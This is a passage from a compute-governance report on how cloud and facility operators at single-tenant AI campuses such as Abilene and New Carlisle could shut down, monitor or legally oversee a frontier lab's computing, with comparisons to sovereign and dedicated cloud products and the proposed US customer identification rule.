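Opening a breaker is the fastest and least selective way to stop a lab's computing, because it turns off a whole hall or building within seconds. Lancium, Crusoe and Oracle can probably each cut power somewhere in the Abilene campus's supply. Disconnecting the campus from the grid might not be enough, because its backup gas plant could supply roughly two-fifths of the servers' and network's maximum power draw if nothing else used its output.

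A sudden cut also has side effects. Araujo and colleagues mention having to start large training jobs slowly to avoid destabilising the power grid, and a sudden drop of several hundred megawatts would presumably be a problem too. The cut also erases the chips' memory, so a training run has to restart from its last saved copy. The lab can continue the run at another site if it has a copy and enough chips there.

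A provider can instead use the management plane to turn off servers one by one or from a list. Half a million Trainium2 chips, at sixteen to a server, fill about 31,000 servers. Software can send that many commands in bulk, so turning them all off would probably take minutes.

The operator of a single-tenant campus can shut down servers without cutting off other customers, but it has difficulty telling the lab's jobs apart. The lab's scheduler assigns servers to train a new model or answer users, and it can reassign them at any time. To stop one training run while leaving ChatGPT or Claude working, the operator would need the lab's help or good evidence of which servers were doing what.

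Switching off a few servers would not be enough either, because a large training job can drop failed servers and carry on, though it might slow down for a while. In a run on 50,000 chips, Araujo and colleagues saw one faulty optical part disturb the connections of three servers and slow the whole run by about a quarter for a minute. The run then recovered without dropping the servers.

### Closing accounts and network links

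A provider can also cancel the lab's logins, so its staff can no longer order or manage servers. On a typical cloud, this would not necessarily stop programs already running. To stop those, the provider would also have to end the server rental or cut off the servers' storage.

Cutting the campus's outside network link would stop inference almost immediately, since users' requests could no longer reach the model. Training might continue for days if its data and storage were on the campus, so a government worried about a dangerous training run couldn't rely on cutting the link to stop it quickly.

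To stop training through the network, the operator would have to break the connections between the chips. Disabling only part of the network is less likely to work under the MRC design, which is meant to keep a job running when parts of the network fail. OpenAI had to reboot four upper-level switches during one training run and did not need to coordinate with the team running it. An operator would have to disable many of those switches at once, or the lower-level ones that connect directly to the servers. Oracle should be able to do this at Abilene, unless its agreement with OpenAI gives OpenAI control of the switches.

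Closing an account can also destroy evidence. Carne explains that Oracle wipes a server as soon as the customer finishes with it, after which not even Oracle can recover the data. If cancelling a lab's contract triggered this wipe, it would erase any logs or model files on the servers' own drives. An investigator would do better to ask Oracle to cut the network and leave the servers switched on.

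### Using the contract

A suspension clause sets out when a provider may stop serving a customer without breaking the contract. Standard cloud terms commonly allow suspension for security threats, illegal use or unpaid bills, sometimes with little notice. A lab that commits to spending tens of billions of dollars can bargain for narrower grounds, longer notice and time to fix the problem before service stops. The terms that OpenAI and Anthropic obtained for Abilene and New Carlisle are not public.

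The clause gives the provider the right to use its technical means of stopping the machines. Without that right, a provider that disconnected a lab could owe damages or face a court order to reconnect it. The clause can take effect within hours or after months, depending on the notice period. The parties can write it as narrowly as they like, even to cover a single model or type of use, but to enforce it that narrowly the provider would have to know which model was running and find the right servers.

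Lancium and Crusoe are in a weaker legal position than Oracle to stop OpenAI. Crusoe's venture leases the buildings to Oracle, so cutting the power would first deprive Oracle of what it pays for. The two companies' best legal route would probably be through Oracle, unless the lease allows them to act directly in an emergency or on a government's order.

Amazon's financial interests make any of these steps less likely. In April 2026 Anthropic committed to spending more than $100 billion on AWS over ten years. Amazon had by then invested $13 billion in Anthropic, and it may invest up to $20 billion more. If Amazon disconnected Anthropic for long, it would lose revenue and damage its own investment. It might also let down the more than 100,000 other customers who use Claude through AWS. Amazon could put some of the Trainium chips to other uses, because its Bedrock service runs most of its inference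 on Trainium, but Claude is one of the most popular model families on Bedrock.

If Oracle disconnected the lab at Abilene, it would still owe rent there and would need another customer quickly. A provider's threat to disconnect a lab is most believable when chips are scarce, because other customers are easiest to find then. The lab would also have the most trouble replacing the chips at that time.

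At Fairwater, Microsoft presumably controls the provider's layers, except for the buildings in Georgia, which QTS owns. When Microsoft runs its own models there, it also controls the lab's layers, so there is no separate customer whose work it could stop. The table covers the two sites where the provider and the lab are separate companies. Entries marked "Inferred" are based on general product design or indirect evidence.

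| Layer | Shared cloud | Bare metal | Colocation | Abilene | New Carlisle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building access and power | Provider or landlord | Provider or landlord | Landlord; tenant for its own hall | Crusoe and Lancium; Oracle for the halls (inferred) | Amazon |
| Remote control of each server | Provider | Provider | Tenant | Oracle (inferred) | Amazon (inferred) |
| Firmware | Provider | Amazon keeps it; Oracle lets the customer change it | Tenant | Oracle, with changes by OpenAI possible (inferred) | Amazon (inferred) |
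| Hypervisor or host operating system | Provider | Customer | Tenant | OpenAI (inferred) | Anthropic, or Amazon if there is a hypervisor (inferred) |
| Switches between servers | Provider | Provider | Tenant | Oracle, perhaps with OpenAI (inferred) | Amazon (inferred) |
| Link to the outside | Provider | Provider | Tenant, through a telecoms company | Oracle (inferred) | Amazon (inferred) |
| Job scheduler | Provider for virtual machines, customer for its own jobs | Customer | Tenant | OpenAI (inferred) | Anthropic (inferred) |
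| Code, keys and weights | Customer | Customer | Tenant | OpenAI (inferred) | Anthropic (inferred) |

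## What the operator can see of the lab's work

A company that can switch off a lab's machines may still not know what the lab is using them for. At Abilene, Crusoe and Lancium can probably cut the power to OpenAI's servers, but they run the building and its electricity supply and see little of the work inside. Oracle, which runs the servers, sees far more, but it has no ordinary way to read OpenAI's code or data.

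### What each company can measure

Most of what an operator sees is telemetry, the automatic measurements engineers use to keep machines and networks running. For their 2024 proposal, Heim and colleagues read cloud providers' privacy policies and interviewed six providers to learn what data providers already collect. The cluster operator's column in the table largely follows their findings, while the facility operator's column is inferred from what running a building involves.

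| Signal | Facility operator | Cluster operator | What it can suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw and heat | Yes, for each hall or building | Yes, often for each server | How hard the machines are working |
| Deliveries | Yes | Yes, for its own equipment | When new chips arrive |
| Chips rented, and for how long | No | Yes, from billing | The most computing the lab could have done |
| Traffic between servers | No | Yes, from the switches | Which servers share a job |
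| Traffic to the outside | No | Yes | Whether the site is serving users |
| Faults | In power and cooling | In servers, chips and network | Which machines a job depends on |
| Volume of stored data | No | Yes, if it runs the storage | Rough size of datasets and saved models |
| Activity inside each chip | No | Sometimes | Whether the chip is training a model |
| Code, data, weights | No | Not normally | |
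| Purpose of a run | No | No | |

The simplest way for a provider to estimate a lab's computing is to use billing data, multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the hours rented and an assumed rate of use. Heim and colleagues calculated that a customer would need about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days to perform 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order, since withdrawn, required labs to report training runs above that size. At the same rate per chip, Abilene's 1.02 million H100-equivalents would perform that many operations in a little over five days.

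This method gives an upper limit, because the customer may divide the time among many jobs or leave chips idle. A take-or-pay bill is even less informative, because it does not vary with use.

Readings from inside the chips reveal more, but the provider may not get them. On bare metal, the lab's own software runs on the server's main processors, so the provider may need the lab's help to learn how busy each chip is. The provider can still measure the server's power draw from outside and the traffic at its own switches.

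The operator cannot tell from these signals what a model is for. The 2023 order had separate reporting rules for models trained mainly on biological sequences, and a provider could not have checked whether a customer's model was one of them. If a lab trained the same model design once on web pages and once on genomes, the two runs could have almost identical power use and network traffic.

### How training and inference look from outside

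In a training run, the chips repeat a cycle in which they process a batch of data, work out how the weights should change, exchange their results and update the weights. In a large run they do this almost in step and pause together to communicate. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes new power equipment for server racks, reports that an H100 chip's power draw falls by about 80 percent within milliseconds at such a pause. The cycle takes about a second, according to *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), so the power draw rises and falls at regular intervals.

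Inference has no such regular pattern, because users' requests arrive at irregular times and the server keeps adding new ones to its batch and dropping finished ones. Training also uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same text, because it has to run the model forwards and then calculate the changes to the weights, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward run.

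Network traffic differs between training and serving users too. In training, fixed groups of chips exchange data in regular bursts and send little outside the site, while a site that serves users exchanges data with the outside all the time. If Anthropic still trains in the evenings on the Rainier chips that serve users by day, as Albergotti reported, Amazon should be able to see the change in both the outside traffic and the power draw.

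Arithmetic precision is a poor guide to whether chips are being used for training or inference. Training was once thought to need more precise arithmetic, but the start-up Inflection AI trained a large model with 8-bit numbers in 2023, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Watching the chips' memory for changing weights would identify training directly, but the same report estimates that this method could take up to three years to develop.

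Training and inference may also become more alike. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how labs train models, the model produces many answers and the lab then adjusts its weights according to how good they were. Producing the answers is inference, so much of the job looks like inference from outside. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the differences classifiers depend on may shrink as training and inference converge.

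Operators also remove the beat in power use because the swings can damage equipment and destabilise the grid. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that gives the chips extra work during the pauses. On a very large training cluster, it removed the pulses completely. *EasyRider* proposes equipment in the rack that would smooth the power draw, so that the load on the grid changed gradually over tens of seconds. With either method, a company that reads only the building's meter could see a nearly flat line during a training run. The cluster operator would still see the rhythm in the traffic between the servers.

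### Experiments in telling them apart

When Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024, the best results came from research computers. Classifiers trained on a public set of more than 3,000 jobs could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95 percent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that most such studies used jobs the researchers had run themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They also thought that even a 5 percent error rate might be too high if a mistake meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

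Accuracy has since improved. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report routinely, such as power, temperature and memory use, sampled once a second. They tested 1,404 runs of training, inference and other programs on nine models of chip, using up to eight chips at once. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2 percent accuracy and wrongly labelled about 3 percent of the other work as training. Its accuracy was above 99 percent even on chip models that were not in its training data. These results depend on the readings being genuine, but the readings come from software that the customer may control.

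A sensor outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and measured the current ten million times a second. Using 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other programs, they built a classifier that distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy on models it was not trained on. But a probe on one chip measures only that chip, so monitoring a whole campus this way would require a great many probes.

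One meter for a whole building would be far cheaper. Kimpson and colleagues tested that idea in a mathematical model of a data center but have not tried it on a real one. In the simulation, their method detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of data, with false alarms in 1 percent of cases. The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. In the model, one job accounts for 90 percent of the computing equipment's peak power, and nothing smooths the load completely. The method detects any regular cycle in power use, so other equipment with a similar cycle could trigger it.

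*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a monitor that checks whether a chip's current matches earlier recordings of the work its operator has declared. Kimpson fitted the monitor only to recordings of inference and idle time on one H200, then placed short bursts of training within the inference. The monitor caught all 188 bursts that counted in the test, usually within about three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The AI model in the test had only 168 million weights. The recordings also had to be complete. When Kimpson left out idle time, the monitor sounded the alarm almost continuously while the chip was idle.

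The evidence closest to a cluster operator's real position comes from Huawei's cloud business. *LLMPrism* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to diagnose slowdowns in customers' training jobs without seeing their code. It uses records from the network switches, which list each transfer's start time, size, duration and the machines it linked. Chips that exchange data belong to the same job, so the program groups them, then uses the size and timing of the transfers to work out how the lab has divided the model and its data among the chips. With one minute of records, it identified every job and its division correctly. It also reconstructed the timing of training steps with an error below 0.3 percent.

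Huawei has used LLMPrism since October 2024 on a platform with tens of thousands of chips. But that platform is for training, and the researchers did not test whether the program could tell training from inference. Oracle should be able to keep similar records at Abilene, though it would probably need to combine records from more switches because OpenAI's network system there spreads each transfer over hundreds of paths.

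All these results come from simulations or from systems far smaller than Abilene. A determined customer could also disguise its signals, though this would usually slow its computing.

### How confidential computing narrows the view

Confidential computing encrypts a customer's programs and data while a machine is using them, as well as in storage and on the network. The hardware keeps the keys away from the provider's software, so a provider that controls the host system still can't read the customer's work. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a version that combines Intel processors with Nvidia's Blackwell chips and protects the model's weights and answers, and users' prompts, including on the links between chips. The hardware also signs a record of the software it loaded at startup, so the customer can check remotely that nobody has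 replaced that software.

The protection on older chips has gaps. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 encrypts neither its own memory nor the direct links between chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a study of the protection's security, reports that Nvidia has left many details of the design unpublished, so customers have to take much of the protection on trust.

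Nothing public shows whether OpenAI or Anthropic uses confidential computing at its campus. The GB200 systems at Abilene pair Blackwell chips with Nvidia's own processors instead of Intel's, so the Intel version of confidential computing would not work there without changes. Rainier uses Amazon's chips, and Amazon relies on its Nitro cards to prevent its staff from accessing customers' memory.

If a lab did use it, the operator would be unable to watch weights change in memory. The operator would keep its other main signals, because encryption hides the contents of a transfer but not its timing or size. LLMPrism needs only the timing, size and endpoints of transfers.

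*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that a customer could also use confidential computing to prove a particular fact about a run to its provider or a regulator without handing over code or data. Heim and colleagues give the examples of proving that a lab ran a certain safety test or did not train on a certain dataset, though in 2024 they described the methods as still unproven in practice.

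### Contract terms, and a customer Microsoft already knew

Contracts can stop a provider from looking at things it could technically see. According to Heim and colleagues, providers generally open customer data only with permission, when the law compels them, or when they need to in order to keep the cluster running. Heim and colleagues also say that a provider that measured customers' computing in detail should state in its terms what it records and how it may use the records.

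A lab that rents from a competitor has good reason to ask for strict limits on what the operator can see. SpaceX trains its own model, Grok, and traffic records from the Colossus machines that Anthropic rents could show how Anthropic organises its training runs. The privacy terms of that deal are secret, as are those for Abilene and New Carlisle.

Microsoft's dealings with the Israeli military in 2025 show how much a provider can learn within such limits. The case involved stored files and AI services on a shared cloud, not a training campus. But Microsoft knew exactly who its customer was and did not know how that customer was using the services.

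Earlier in 2025, the Associated Press reported that the Israeli military used Azure, Microsoft's cloud, to transcribe and translate intelligence from mass surveillance, as Fortune recounts. Microsoft reviewed the matter. On 6 August the Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military intelligence unit, was using Azure to store and process intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (summarised in Human Rights Watch, 2025). On 15 August Microsoft announced that it had hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a formal review, and noted that its standard terms prohibit this kind of use (Microsoft, 2025).

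The reviewers relied on Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents, emails and other business records, and did not open the customer's files, as Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, explained to staff on 25 September in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review*. They found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry of defence's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft then disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions.

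The journalists' sources told them what the business records did not show, most importantly that the stored files were recordings of phone calls and whose calls they were. Smith acknowledged that some of these sources had information that Microsoft "could not access" because of its privacy commitments. The sources told the Guardian that the unit planned to move the archive to Amazon's cloud. According to a Guardian report quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, so the data was probably gone before Microsoft acted.

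In June 2026 Microsoft closed the review with its findings unchanged. Its *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* confirms that neither the company nor its lawyers ever looked at the content. Microsoft promises better checks before signing national security contracts and describes a new channel for employees to report suspected misuse, anonymously if they wish. Both measures rely on people learning about a customer's plans, which telemetry cannot reveal.

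A lab's campus would produce the same kind of business records. These could show Oracle how much capacity OpenAI had used and which services it had ordered, and Oracle's engineers might know more from working with OpenAI's. To learn what a model was for, Oracle would have to ask OpenAI or hear it from someone there.

### Does having one customer help?

All known use of the Abilene campus is OpenAI's, so Oracle can attribute the whole site's power, traffic and storage to one lab. Crusoe can gauge OpenAI's overall activity from the electricity supply without access to Oracle's systems. By contrast, an operator with many customers first has to work out whose activity it is seeing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends assuming that one actor might be coordinating all the jobs a cloud provider receives from different customers.

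Having one customer can also strengthen the signal. When one training job takes up most of a cluster, the power swings of the chips add up across the site, as *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* explains. On a shared cloud, the swings from many unrelated jobs would partly cancel out. A long contract would also give the operator time to record the lab's normal work and check later activity against it, as Kimpson did with one chip.

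But one customer can run many jobs. OpenAI may train one model, test several others and answer users at the same time, and Oracle would still have to tell these jobs apart by their traffic. A large customer is also more likely to rent bare metal, write its own low-level software and negotiate strict privacy terms. A classifier trained on ordinary customers' work might do badly on its unusual software.

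Having a single tenant probably makes it easier for the operator to monitor large runs. If its contract lets it look, Oracle should be able to tell when a run on tens of thousands of chips begins and ends, and to calculate the most computation the run could have used. It has no advantage over an ordinary cloud provider in learning which model the lab is training or why.

At Fairwater, OpenAI's jobs may share a cluster with Microsoft's. Microsoft knows which jobs are its own and can subtract them from the total, but QTS, which owns the Georgia buildings, would see only the total.

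## Earlier forms of single-customer cloud: dedicated regions, on-premises cloud and sovereign cloud

Cloud companies ran machines for single customers long before anyone built an AI campus. Banks, hospitals, ministries and armies wanted cloud software but could not always keep their data in another country or in a building shared with other customers. Providers designed products for them, some of which run in the customer's own data center. Authorities then had to decide whether these products were still cloud services, and their decisions are the closest precedents for a site like Abilene.

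The products differ in who provides the building, who owns the machines, who staffs them, who can update the system or cut it off, and which company holds the customer's account. The account matters for oversight because a provider uses it to record who its customer is.

### Provider machines in the customer's building

AWS Outposts are racks of servers that AWS owns and installs on a customer's premises. According to AWS's *Outposts rack maintenance*, AWS patches the software, updates the firmware, monitors performance and sends a team to replace failed parts at a time the customer agrees to. When the team replaces a server, it destroys a security key so that nobody can read any data left on it. The customer supplies the power and the network connection.

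The customer can also unplug the racks, which OpenAI probably can't do at Abilene. An Outpost receives commands over a link from an AWS region, one of the groups of data centers from which AWS sells its services. If the link fails, running programs continue, but commands to start or stop machines may not work. The rack stores its measurements for up to seven days and may then lose them. A customer could therefore cut AWS off from its racks by pulling out a cable, but it would lose some of its own ability to manage them.

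AWS AI Factories apply the same idea to AI chips. Customers can choose hardware including Trainium2, which Anthropic uses at New Carlisle, and Nvidia's GB200 systems, which OpenAI uses at Abilene. The customer provides a finished data center that it owns or leases, and AWS installs the equipment in about three to six months. Only AWS staff may operate the equipment, although the customer can ask that local staff hold a certain nationality or security clearance. Amazon compares an AI Factory to a private AWS region.

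The customer's administrator decides which AWS accounts may use the factory. For those accounts, it appears in the AWS console as one more location. AWS holds all of these accounts. The customer is responsible for the building, whereas at Abilene the provider is. The provider runs the machines in both cases.

### A whole region for one organisation

Oracle will install an entire cloud region in a data center that the customer chooses. A Dedicated Region offers more than 200 of Oracle's services and can start with three racks. According to Oracle's *Dedicated Region Overview*, the customer controls the building, its entrances and its cooling, while Oracle installs, patches and monitors the system around the clock.

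Oracle still owns the machines, which stand in what its *OCI Dedicated Region FAQ* calls a secure area. Oracle's staff repair the hardware and destroy old data there. The customer commits to five years of use and pays for the services it uses. The region has its own management console and no connection to Oracle's public regions, but Oracle still upgrades it.

On some of its other on-premises products, Oracle lets customers approve, record and end its engineers' login sessions. Oracle notes that this control does not cover automated tools, so Oracle's software would still have access even if a customer refused every engineer.

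A single-customer cloud can have many users. An organisation can divide a Dedicated Region among its departments, each with its own account and administrators, if it arranges this with Oracle before the region is built. An AI Factory can serve a "trusted community" of separate organisations. In both cases, a regulator could not identify all the users from the name on the contract, but should be able to from the provider's account records.

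These products are also much smaller than an AI campus. Oracle says a Dedicated Region can grow to more than 450 racks. Abilene's roughly 400,000 chips would fill about 5,500 racks at 72 chips per rack.

### Disconnected systems and classified regions

Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped does not connect to Google. Google surveys the customer's site and draws up a design, and a hardware maker ships the racks. According to Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, the software arrives on a portable drive, and the customer can check that nobody has altered the software. The management plane is on site. Customers can run the system themselves or use a trusted partner, according to Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped documentation*.

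Google therefore can't update the system remotely, switch it off or see how heavily the customer uses it. If Google refused to supply new versions, the customer's system would still work, but any security flaws would go unrepaired. Google is still developing the product, and Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped 1.16.2 release notes* (2026) date from July.

Defence and security agencies are obvious buyers. Google Cloud, in an older brochure for the product, then called GDC Hosted, cited its place on the Pentagon's Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract and a planned pilot with a Singapore government technology centre. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are also on the Pentagon contract, which covers unclassified, secret and top-secret work.

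The American government's classified cloud regions are older than these products. Amazon opened one for the CIA and the other intelligence agencies in 2014, under a contract that press reports put at $600 million. The provider normally owns the machines in such a region and runs them with security-cleared staff, on networks cut off from the public internet. Little is public about where the buildings are or when a provider could suspend service.

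### Local staff, or a local company in charge

A sovereign cloud is meant to keep data and control over the service within one country or the EU. Most sovereign clouds have many customers, but they are relevant here because they often separate the company that writes the software from the people who run it.

The AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in the German state of Brandenburg on 15 January 2026, is still run entirely by Amazon employees. AWS's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a German parent company with three subsidiaries, one of which owns the infrastructure and another of which employs the operating staff. Customers in the EU sign their contracts with a different Amazon company, in Luxembourg. Only people who live in the EU may run the cloud, and AWS is gradually restricting these jobs to EU citizens. Customers need a new account because accounts from other AWS regions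 do not work there.

Amazon also planned for the service being cut off from the United States. According to Amazon's *AWS launches AWS European Sovereign Cloud and announces expansion across Europe* (2026), the service can run indefinitely without outside communications, and in exceptional cases its European staff can use a copy of the source code to maintain it. Amazon plans to extend the service to Belgium, the Netherlands and Portugal, and customers can add Outposts or AI Factories in their own buildings.

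A company that buys Oracle Alloy becomes what Oracle calls an operator. It sells Oracle's services under its own brand, sets the prices and handles the customers' accounts. Oracle supplies the platform and the software updates. The operator's staff can do basic patching, while Oracle deals with unusual upgrades and outages. The Saudi telecoms company stc is one operator. If a government asked Oracle to identify the customers of such a cloud, Oracle could name the operator but might have to ask it who its customers are.

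In France, local companies run versions of Google's and Microsoft's clouds. S3NS, owned by the defence and technology group Thales, operates a Google Cloud region separately from Google's public cloud. Thales is extending the model to Germany. A second region there is in preview and should open fully by the end of 2026, according to Aviation Defence Universe's *Thales announces strategic partnership with Google Cloud*.

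Bleu, which Capgemini and Orange own in equal shares, offers Microsoft 365 and Azure. It became generally available in October with several dozen services and should offer about a hundred in total by the end of the year (Clapaud, 2026, *Le cloud Bleu est là*).

The table applies the five questions to each product, with Abilene for comparison. "Inferred" again marks an entry that follows from the circumstances.

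| | Building | Machines | Staff | Who can update it or cut it off | Who holds the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWS Outposts | Customer | AWS | AWS | AWS; the customer can unplug it | AWS |
| AWS AI Factories | Customer, owned or leased | AWS (inferred) | AWS | AWS; the customer controls the power (inferred) | AWS |
| Oracle Dedicated Region | Customer | Oracle | Oracle; customer for the building | Oracle; the customer controls the power | Oracle |
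| Google air-gapped | Customer or partner | Customer or partner (inferred) | Customer or partner | Customer or partner; Google supplies new versions | Customer or partner (inferred) |
| US classified regions | Not public | Provider | Provider's cleared staff | Provider, on secret terms | Provider (inferred) |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon's German companies | Amazon's German companies | EU residents working for Amazon | The same staff; Amazon writes the software | AWS, in a separate European system |
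| Oracle Alloy | Operator | Not public | Operator and Oracle | Operator for routine patches, Oracle for the rest | Operator |
| S3NS and Bleu | Local company or its landlord (inferred) | Local company (inferred) | Local company | Local company; Google or Microsoft writes the software | Local company |
| Abilene | Crusoe and its investors | Oracle | Oracle; Crusoe for the building | Oracle; Crusoe and Lancium can cut the power (inferred) | Oracle |

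### How American and French authorities class them

Under the definition of cloud computing that American agencies use, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2011, a service with one customer can still be a cloud. The definition includes the "private cloud", which serves a single organisation, on or off its premises. That organisation or another company may own and run the cloud.

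A single-customer cloud may still escape the checks that apply to other clouds. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, assesses the security of cloud services for US agencies. The 2011 memo that established the program exempted private clouds that served one organisation and were entirely inside a federal building. A 2024 memo changed the scope but still excludes certain systems that only one agency uses. FedRAMP does not cover classified regions, which the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies authorise themselves.

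The exemption made sense because an agency could inspect a system in its own building. Abilene would not have qualified, even with a government customer, because a developer owns the building.

France's equivalent is SecNumCloud, a security qualification from the national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI. When ANSSI (2025) applied it to S3NS, it classed the service as infrastructure, platform (ready-made environments for building software) and container (packaged programs) cloud computing. ANSSI has also qualified clouds for single customers. Orange Business' *Strengthening digital trust* describes the qualification of the company's "dedicated and private" infrastructure service. Le Monde Informatique's *Free Pro décroche SecNumCloud 3.2 pour son cloud privé* (2026) reported that Free Pro, the business arm of the telecoms group iliad, announced the qualification of its Dedicated Secure Cloud on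 1 December 2026.

SecNumCloud is much stricter about ownership. Under version 3.2, shareholders based outside the EU may hold no more than 24 percent of the provider individually and 39 percent together. That excludes the AWS European Sovereign Cloud, which Amazon owns, even though people living in Europe run it. The rule allows Google's software if Thales runs it, as it does through S3NS, which qualified in December 2025. Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification* says ANSSI closely examines the role of any non-European company in the service. Bleu was still waiting to qualify in October, when FrenchWeb's *Microsoft 365 dans le cloud Bleu* (2026) gave the end of the year as the expected date.

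Boero (2026) reports in *La norme de sécurité SecNumCloud 3.2 devient obligatoire* that in August 2026 the French prime minister made the SecNumCloud qualification compulsory for private cloud companies that host the state's most sensitive data.

Disconnecting the machines does not satisfy the French authorities either. In July, Microsoft and the French AI company Mistral announced a "sovereign" offer that included a disconnected mode. Belfiore (2026) explained in *Non, la "souveraineté" vendue par Microsoft et Mistral n'est pas reconnue* that the offer did not fit the French legal definition. In *Microsoft intègre l’IA dans Azure en local*, Ducellier (2026) similarly thought that Microsoft's on-site version of Azure was useful for keeping services running but did not protect them from the reach of American law.

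### Can foreign law reach a locally run cloud?

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data that a provider under US jurisdiction possesses or controls, even if the data is stored abroad. AWS says that since it began counting in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. It adds that it can hand over only data it is technically able to read, and that providers can challenge orders that conflict with another country's law.

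AWS also points out that the act covers any provider with operations in the United States, wherever it is based. This is a fair objection to the French rules, since Capgemini, which owns half of Bleu, has a large American business. But a US court would have to find that Capgemini controlled Bleu's data, which is harder to show for a joint venture than for a subsidiary that Amazon owns outright.

AWS's record on past requests is reassuring, but a future government could make different demands. Encryption wouldn't help if an American order required Amazon to stop serving a customer rather than hand over data. Amazon's copy of the source code and its European staff are meant for that situation. Nobody has yet tested whether a subsidiary's staff would keep a service running after its parent company received a lawful order to stop it. S3NS and Bleu would be better placed to continue, but they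 would eventually need updates from Google and Microsoft.

Opinion outside France is more favourable to AWS. Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's cybersecurity agency, welcomed a separately run European service as the right future for the large American providers and said her agency would monitor its security and sovereignty features. Mogull (2026), in *AWS Launches European Sovereign Cloud*, called the service a tremendous advance but warned companies to learn its limits. CCS Insight's *AWS European Sovereign Cloud Launch* reports that many buyers still doubt whether a provider headquartered outside Europe can be sovereign in practice.

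The EU has yet to settle the argument. It has been drafting a certification scheme for cloud services since 2020. Some early drafts had requirements similar to France's, but a 2024 draft removed them. In October 2025 the European Commission published a framework for its own cloud purchases that scores providers on factors such as who owns them, which laws apply to them and who operates the service. The Commission also planned a Cloud and AI Development Act. In March 2026, while the EU was still preparing its cloud and AI strategy, Szczepanski (2026) asked in *Trusted Cloud* whether the French standard could shape a European market without harming Europe's own providers.

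### How far the precedent carries

None of these authorities ruled that a service wasn't cloud because it had only one customer or stood on that customer's premises. By that standard, Abilene is easier to classify as cloud than an Outpost, because Oracle controls the machines and OpenAI doesn't control the building. A lab that argued its campus was too dedicated to count as cloud would have to explain why a Dedicated Secure Cloud in France does count.

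The authorities also looked beyond the contract, asking who owned the provider, who employed the engineers and whether anyone abroad could stop the service. An AI regulator could ask Oracle or Amazon the same questions, and most of the answers would be easier to check than what a lab is training.

SecNumCloud protects customers from their provider and the provider's government, so a provider does well if outsiders can see little and cannot interfere. But a regulator relying on customer verification needs a provider that can see enough to report a customer and can disconnect it. Google has almost no power over a customer of its air-gapped cloud, and the same isolation would leave it with almost nothing to report.

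The customers also want different things. A ministry that buys a sovereign cloud accepts fewer services, and sometimes a long wait, to keep the provider out. Frontier labs have mostly put scale and speed first. Anthropic rents Colossus from a competitor that can end the deal on 90 days' notice from 2027, which few defence ministries would accept. The French and American decisions are therefore weak evidence of what a lab would concede if a government asked the lab's provider to monitor it.

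Labs could come to want more isolation, for example to protect model weights from spies. If a lab bought an AI Factory for its own building, AWS would still run the machines and hold the accounts, so a duty to check customers would still work. If the lab bought a disconnected system, the supplier might know little beyond what it learned from the site survey and the rack order.

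## Whether the proposed US customer identification rule covers a single-tenant campus

The United States has no general rule in force that requires cloud companies to identify their customers. The closest is a rule the Commerce Department proposed in January 2024, whose definitions are detailed enough to test against the contracts at Abilene, Project Rainier and Fairwater. On the most natural reading, it would cover the contracts through which OpenAI and Anthropic get their machines, but it would require almost nothing of Oracle and Amazon because both labs are American.

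### Two orders about foreign users

The proposal goes back to *Executive Order 13984*, which President Trump signed in 2021, the day before he left office. The order responded to foreign hacking groups that rented American servers to attack American targets, then moved to new servers and destroyed the evidence before investigators could reach it. It told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who opened an account. In September 2021, Commerce asked for public comments on how to do this.

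In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110, on AI, gave the Commerce Department two more tasks. It had to require providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, and to make sure that foreign companies reselling American cloud services checked their own customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined all the requirements in one proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), and took comments until 29 April 2024.

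Both orders rely on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over dealings with foreigners during a declared national emergency. That helps explain why nearly every duty in the proposal concerns foreign customers.

Commerce's cost estimates show that it had in mind providers with many customers. It assumed that a provider would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year and spend about 20 minutes on each, at a cost of $39. The provider at a single-tenant campus has one account, which may last for many years.

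### What counts as infrastructure as a service

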